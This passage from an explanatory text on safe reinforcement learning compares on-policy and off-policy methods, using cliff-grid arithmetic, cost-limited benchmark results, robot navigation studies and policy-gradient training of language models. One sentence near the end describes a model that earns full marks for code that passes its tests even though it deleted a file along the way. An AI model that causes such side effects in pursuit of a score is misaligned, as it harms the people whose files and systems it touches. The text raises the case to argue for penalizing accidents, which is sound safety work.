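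Meyn proved that the weights eventually stay below a fixed bound. Liu and colleagues showed how fast this happens. If the step size falls in proportion to 1/t, the average squared length of the weight vector after t steps is at most

B₁‖w₀‖²/(t + t₀)^{B₂α} + B₃.

The part that depends on the starting weights w₀ fades, leaving the constant B₃, which depends on the discount rate, the number of states and actions, and the size of the rewards and features. The theorem also requires ε to be small enough and κ to start from a large enough constant, so the agent has to stay fairly close to its greedy policy.

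The proof requires the average update to change smoothly with the weights, so it doesn't cover ε-greedy behaviour, where action probabilities can jump. If two actions are worth 5.00 and 5.01, a tiny change in the weights can swap their order, and with ε = 0.1 the probability of choosing the one that was ahead drops from 95% to 5%. Under ε-softmax with κ = 1, both probabilities would stay near 50%.

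Liu and colleagues also tested unmodified Q-learning on a version of Baird's example, and the weights stayed bounded in all ten runs of 1,500 steps. This is probably a mild test, because every action in their version leads to the seventh state, so after the first step the agent visits the same states whatever its policy is. That removes much of the mismatch that made the original diverge, so the theorem is better evidence than the experiment.

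These results narrow the gap between Q-learning and Sarsa. Q-learning with linear function approximation can be stable, depending on which policy collects the data. An agent that explores a little around its own greedy policy can keep its weights bounded, much like Sarsa. The guarantee doesn't extend to learning from a log of somebody else's decisions or from a cautious controller that ignores the agent's estimates, which are two of the main uses of off-policy learning.

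Bounded weights can still give poor values. Liu and colleagues prove that Q-learning with an ε-softmax behaviour policy approaches the optimal values when the values are stored in a table, but with linear function approximation they only show that the weights reach a bounded set. They also cite a proof by Kane and colleagues that finding the best policy can be computationally intractable even when the features can represent the optimal values exactly. Their results don't cover neural networks, and they note that existing analyses of Q-learning with neural networks all modify the algorithm.

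Rawat, writing in 2026, still describes these methods as brittle. Small implementation details can determine whether they converge or diverge, and they can settle on a poor policy without warning. A designer therefore can't rely on stable values as evidence of a good policy and has to measure the policy's return as well. This is easy in a simulator, where Rawat notes that new experience from the policy being studied takes almost no effort to collect, but there is also less need for old data there. With a fixed log from a hospital, the designer has to estimate the return off-policy too, from the same limited records.

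## Does on-policy training cause fewer accidents in larger systems?

Tests on simulated robots don't show that on-policy training causes fewer accidents. On-policy methods usually need more steps to learn a task, and every extra step is another chance for an accident. The off-policy methods in these tests also differ from Q-learning, because they allow for at least some of their own random actions. The contrast between Sarsa and Q-learning on the cliff grid therefore doesn't apply directly to them.

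### Accidents per step and accidents in total

Suppose an off-policy learner has twice as many accidents per step as an on-policy learner, but needs only a tenth of the steps to learn the same task:

| Learner | Accidents per 1,000 steps | Steps needed | Accidents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | 2 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| On-policy | 1 | 10 million | 10,000 |

The on-policy learner has half the accident rate but takes ten times as many steps, so it has five times as many accidents. To have fewer in total, it would need a rate below 0.2 per 1,000 steps, a tenth of the other learner's.

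On the cliff grid, Q-learning's agent falls about 0.32 times per episode on the edge route, and Sarsa's falls about 0.026 times per episode on the top row. Over 500 episodes, that makes about 160 falls for Q-learning and 13 for Sarsa, not counting falls before each agent has found its route. Even if Sarsa took longer to train, it would still fall fewer times in total unless it needed more than 12 times as many episodes.

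Whether the accident rate is enough to compare two learners depends on when training stops. If a robot learns on a factory floor for exactly one month, both learners take the same number of steps, and the one with the lower rate has fewer accidents. If engineers train the robot until it can do the job, the learners may need different numbers of steps, so the engineers have to multiply each learner's rate by its number of steps. The rate usually falls during training, so the total is the area under the accident-rate curve, not the final rate multiplied by the number of steps.

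### Training under a cost limit

On the cliff grid, the penalty for falling is part of the reward. The larger benchmarks record accidents separately, as a cost, and the designer sets a limit d on the average cost per episode. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while staying within the limit.

A common method gives the cost an adjustable price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the agent to maximise

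return − λ(cost − d).

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, give the standard rule for adjusting the price, where η is a step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)).

With d = 25, η = 0.01 and λ = 1, a cost of 65 raises λ to 1.4. If the cost then drops to 15, λ falls to 1.3. The designer chooses how much cost is acceptable and no longer has to guess how large a penalty will keep the cost at that level.

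The penalty weight λ rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit, so the method can't prevent early accidents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, warns that the policy may break the limit while λ is still adapting. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe a second problem. Once the policy is within the limit, λ falls, the reward dominates again, and the next updates may push the policy back over. The cost can therefore swing above and below the limit for a long time.

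Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead searches for a small change to the policy that improves the reward and, according to a local approximation, keeps the expected cost within the limit. It checks the change against estimates of reward and cost before accepting it.

A cost limit of this kind permits a certain rate of accidents. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. An agent that stays exactly at the limit throughout training has 25,000 unsafe steps in a run of 1 million steps and 250,000 in a run of 10 million. If both kinds of learner keep to the same limit, the one that learns in fewer steps has fewer accidents.

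### How SAC and TD3 differ from Q-learning

Most studies compare PPO or TRPO with SAC or TD3. PPO and TRPO are on-policy methods that collect fresh experience with the current policy, adjust the policy directly and keep each change small. SAC and TD3 are off-policy because they learn from a replay buffer. They train one set of neural networks to estimate action values and another to choose actions. The suffix "-Lag" marks a version with a Lagrange multiplier, as in PPO-Lag or SAC-Lag.

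SAC's policy is random by design. Its update target uses a next action drawn from the current policy, even when the stored step came from an older policy. In this respect it resembles Expected Sarsa with a replay buffer, and near a cliff its values would reflect the risk of randomly stepping off. The target also includes a bonus for acting randomly, which raises the value of states where random actions do no harm.

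TD3's policy picks a single action, and the agent adds noise to it while exploring. TD3 also adds a little noise to the next action in its target, so its values account for small deviations from the chosen action. Neither TD3 nor SAC takes the maximum over all actions, as Q-learning does. PPO and SAC differ much more in where their data come from than in whether they account for their own randomness, so the cliff example gives little reason to expect PPO to be safer.

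### On-policy methods in Safety-Gymnasium

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei introduced Safety Gym at OpenAI in 2019. In it, simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots and tasks, including running tasks in which the robot earns more reward for moving faster, but exceeding a speed limit counts as a safety violation.

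They compared ordinary PPO with eight on-policy methods that have a cost limit of 25. The next table gives some of the results as return/cost, with PPO's return and the cost limit both set to 1:

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 1.00 / 38.33 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.15 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
| Point robot, goals | 1.00 / 1.93 | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
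| Car, goals | 1.00 / 2.38 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.82 / 1.09 | 0.78 / 1.63 |
| Car, buttons | 1.00 / 16.09 | 0.01 / 0.47 | −0.04 / 1.08 | 0.08 / 1.75 |

Ordinary PPO exceeded the limit on all 26 single-robot tasks, by factors between 1.3 and 38. PPO learns on-policy, but its reward doesn't include the accidents, so it doesn't learn to avoid them. Sarsa would also walk along the cliff edge if falling didn't lower its return.

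On the running tasks, Ji and colleagues report that adding a cost limit to PPO (PPO-Lag) reduced the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. Of the 20 tasks with goals, buttons, boxes and circular tracks, PPO-Lag still exceeded the limit on 6, and TRPO-Lag and CPO each exceeded it on 12.

A low cost can also mean that the robot did very little. On the task with the car and the buttons, PPO-Lag stayed below half the limit but earned only 1% of PPO's reward. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives a similar warning about a simulated driving task. After 1 million steps on one level, the training cost was about 269 for PPO and 36 for CPO. But the cost on this task rises with the distance travelled, and a car that barely moves rarely crashes, so these numbers don't show which method is safer.

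Results also depend on the software implementation. Ji and colleagues ran CPO on the car-and-buttons task in three software libraries and measured costs of 1.75, 3.65 and 3.30 times the limit. On the task with the point robot and goals, PPO-Lag exceeded the limit in one library (1.50 times) but stayed under it in another (0.77 times).

### On-policy and off-policy methods after equal steps

Liu, Zhang and Cong trained both kinds of method for the same number of steps, on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. The ant, half-cheetah, hopper and walker trained for 1 million steps, and the rest for 3 million. CUP is another on-policy method with a cost limit. Each entry is the average return and cost of the finished policies, from 100 test episodes for each of five training runs:

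| Task | SAC-Lag (off-policy) | TD3-Lag (off-policy) | CPO (on-policy) | CUP (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 / 22.1 | 2,540 / 20.0 | 2,369 / 35.2 | 2,164 / 51.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,186 / 9.9 | 1,802 / 30.4 | 1,727 / 17.8 |
| Hopper | 932 / 17.1 | 1,096 / 72.9 | 1,105 / 61.1 | 1,386 / 10.9 |
| Walker | 921 / 27.1 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 1,520 / 44.9 | 2,136 / 119.4 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 / 0.5 | 6,085 / 28.6 | 5,393 / 1.7 | 3,966 / 13.8 |
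| Point robot, goals | 20.6 / 21.3 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 7.1 / 19.4 | 9.9 / 18.5 |
| Car, goals | 34.8 / 25.9 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 12.1 / 29.6 | 17.2 / 11.9 |
| Point robot, buttons | 32.6 / 26.9 | 34.7 / 16.5 | 12.0 / 31.1 | 6.9 / 24.4 |

CPO exceeded the limit on six tasks, SAC-Lag on four, TD3-Lag on three and CUP on two. CPO and CUP are both on-policy, so whether a method is on-policy doesn't predict how many tasks it exceeds the limit on.

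The returns differ more clearly. On the last three tasks, the off-policy methods earned between 1.7 and 5 times as much as the on-policy ones, at similar costs. With the point robot and goals, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag had about one unit of cost per unit of reward, CUP about 1.9 and CPO about 2.7. Liu and colleagues note that CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training ended and may need more steps, which would add to their accidents.

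SAC-Lag's cost of 195.3 for the half-cheetah probably comes from a single failed run. The standard deviation is 389.3, as we would expect if one of the five runs had a cost near 975 and the other four almost none. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the robot in that run would have been speeding nearly all the time.

Keswani and colleagues tested the same two off-policy methods with the same limit, and some of their numbers are very different:

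| Task and method | Liu and colleagues | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, SAC-Lag | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,777 / 7.2 |
| Humanoid, TD3-Lag | 6,085 / 28.6 | 5,405 / 0.2 |
| Car with goals, SAC-Lag | 34.8 / 25.9 | 11.9 / 17.3 |

With so much variation between two tests of one algorithm, a moderate difference between an on-policy and an off-policy algorithm is weak evidence.

Changing how a method is trained can also matter more than whether it is on-policy or off-policy. Liu and colleagues' method, SGPC, modifies SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag. When the agent's action is predicted to break the limit, based on the learned cost values, SGPC tries a few random variations of the action and trains the policy towards a nearby one with a lower predicted cost. Both modified methods are still off-policy, and both stayed within the limit on all eight tasks. SAC's average cost for the half-cheetah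 fell from 195.3 to 0.

Sarsa and Q-learning differ in only one term of their update formula, so we can attribute their different routes to that term. CPO and SAC-Lag differ in much more, including how they estimate the cost, how far an update can change the policy, how often they reuse a step and how randomly they act. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which SAC-Lag needs less experience than early methods such as CPO but has biased value estimates, while PPO-Lag changes its policy more steadily but needs more experience. A cleaner test would keep the networks, the update and the amount of randomness the same, and change only whether the learner may use old data.

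### Accidents while the agent collects data

Tests of a finished policy can miss many of the accidents that happened during training, especially with off-policy methods. An on-policy method runs the policy it is learning, so its accident rate at any point is the same in testing as in training. An off-policy agent can collect data with a riskier policy than the one it will use later.

This happened with COX-Q, a method from *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026). While collecting data, the agent prefers actions that might be very good, as long as their predicted cost is acceptable. On running tasks with a speed limit, its test cost soon fell almost to 0, but its cost during data collection stayed near the allowed maximum. Anyone who saw only the test results would conclude that the agent had hardly any accidents.

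COX-Q also learned from much less data than the on-policy methods in the same comparison, so at a similar safety cost per episode it would have fewer accidents before reaching a given level of skill. The other methods had higher training costs on at least one task, which the paper attributes to optimistic exploration without a cost limit. The accidents came from the behaviour policy, which the designer can make cautious as easily as optimistic.

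Errors in the learned cost values cause accidents as well. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that off-policy methods with a Lagrange multiplier considerably underestimate the cost and therefore break the limit. The mechanism resembles Q-learning's overestimation of rewards. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 27, and each estimate is independently 5 too high or 5 too low. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate expects a cost of

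0.75 × 22 + 0.25 × 32 = 24.5,

which is within a limit of 25, although the true cost is above it. The multiplier then falls when it should rise.

Wu and colleagues corrected this by making the agent more cautious where its cost estimates are uncertain. They report final results comparable to those of the best on-policy methods, with far fewer samples and much less violation of the limit during training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes most violations during training to the same error, both for methods with a multiplier and for methods such as CPO. If only one of two algorithms being compared corrects the error, their accident counts will differ even if both learn on-policy.

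### Robots that learned from recorded data

In *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation*, Morad, Blumenkamp and colleagues (2024) compared Q-learning with versions of Expected Sarsa on real robots. Teams of three or five wheeled DJI RoboMasters had to follow instructions such as "navigate to the left edge" without hitting each other or leaving an arena 3.8 metres wide.

All the data came from a single robot that chose among nine actions at random, once per second, for 90 minutes. The program combined the robot's records to simulate a team. If two copies of the robot would have been in the same place at the same time, the program counted a collision and lowered their reward. Training therefore involved no real collisions between robots, which even the most cautious live training could not guarantee.

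Morad and colleagues compared four ways of learning from these records:

- Max Q is ordinary Q-learning.
- Mean Q uses the plain average of the next values, which makes it Expected Sarsa for the random policy that collected the data.
- Soft Q is Expected Sarsa for a policy that prefers better actions but still gives every action some probability.
- CQL is Q-learning with an extra term that keeps the values of rarely tried actions low.

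In a simulator built from the robot's records, Mean Q and Soft Q ended closer to their goals and had fewer collisions than Max Q and CQL. In tests on real robots, five robots using Soft Q completed 19 of 20 tasks with familiar instructions and 18 of 20 with new ones. Three robots using Mean Q completed 9 of 10 tasks with familiar instructions and 8 of 10 with new ones. Across the Mean Q and Soft Q tests, teams of three had no collisions in 40 minutes, and teams of five had two light scrapes in 20 minutes.

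The real-robot tests don't show that these policies were safer than Q-learning's. The robots trained with Max Q or CQL also avoided collisions, but only by driving to the edge of the arena and staying there, while those trained with Expected Sarsa reached their goals. Expected Sarsa had fewer collisions only in simulation, and the simulator could detect a collision but not model what happened to the robots afterwards.

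The cause of the difference is uncertain too. Mean Q estimates a position's value as if every robot will keep moving at random, so it gives crowded places low values, which could produce the same kind of detour as on the cliff grid. But Max Q's value estimates also became unreliable after about 15,000 rounds of training, because it took the maximum over actions with little data. Morad and colleagues cite the cliff example in support of the safer policies and attribute Q-learning's lower return there to imperfect values, but Q-learning's values in that example are correct for its target policy.

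### Language models and their own samples

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A scoring program or another model then grades the answer, and the update makes the tokens of good answers more likely.

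GRPO draws several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the update pushes the model towards the first answer and away from the others. GRPO needs no table or network of values, so it has no update target that could use the highest next value, as Q-learning does, or the value of the next action taken, as Sarsa does.

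Both methods score answers that the model sampled, including any unlucky tokens, so like Sarsa they improve the policy as sampled. Suppose a direct solution takes 200 tokens, and each has a 0.1% chance of being one that ruins the result. The solution succeeds with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. If a longer solution that checks its own work succeeds 90% of the time, training favours the longer one, even if both would always succeed when the model picked its most likely token every time.

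The comparison with the cliff is only partly accurate, because an ε-greedy agent can't change how often it makes a random move, while a policy-gradient method can make a wrong token less likely in the places where it does harm. If the chance of a wrong token falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the direct solution succeeds 98% of the time and the check is no longer worthwhile.

A policy-gradient agent on the cliff grid could walk along the edge for the same reason. The break-even rate of ε = 0.008 corresponds to a 0.2% chance of stepping down from each edge square. The agent can get below 0.2% by acting less randomly beside the cliff, so on-policy training may lead it back to the edge even if it still acts quite randomly elsewhere.

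The score also has to penalize accidents. If a model gets full marks for a program that passes its tests, even when it deleted a file along the way, training on its own samples does nothing to discourage the deletion. Cost limits are one possible remedy, and Ji and colleagues point to studies that used safe reinforcement learning to make language models less toxic.

### When on-policy training is slightly off-policy

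PPO and GRPO are strictly on-policy only if the samples come from the policy that the update changes. Large training systems often use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute the updates. The two may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so they can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. The generator's probabilities then define the behaviour policy, and the trainer's define the target policy.

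For a single token the difference may be tiny, such as 0.500 in one program and 0.505 in the other. But over a whole answer the errors multiply, like importance-sampling weights. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities typically varies by 0.01 per token, and the errors are independent, the answer's ratio is typically off by these factors:

| Length of the answer | Typical variation in the logarithm | Factor, up or down |
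|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 | 2.7 |

Developers can make the two programs compute the same probabilities, or multiply each token's update by the ratio of those probabilities. Capping the ratio keeps a few rare tokens from dominating the update but leaves some bias.

Reusing samples has a similar effect. PPO usually makes several updates from one batch, and after the first update the samples come from an older policy. It therefore divides each token's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding changes that push this ratio outside a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If the old probability comes from the trainer instead of the generator, the ratio starts at exactly 1 and doesn't reflect the mismatch between the two programs.

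The accident rate depends on the probabilities in the program that will run the finished model. Suppose a harmful token has a probability of 0.1% in the trainer and 0.2% in the generator. If users get the generator's version, they will see the token twice as often as they would under the trainer's probabilities.
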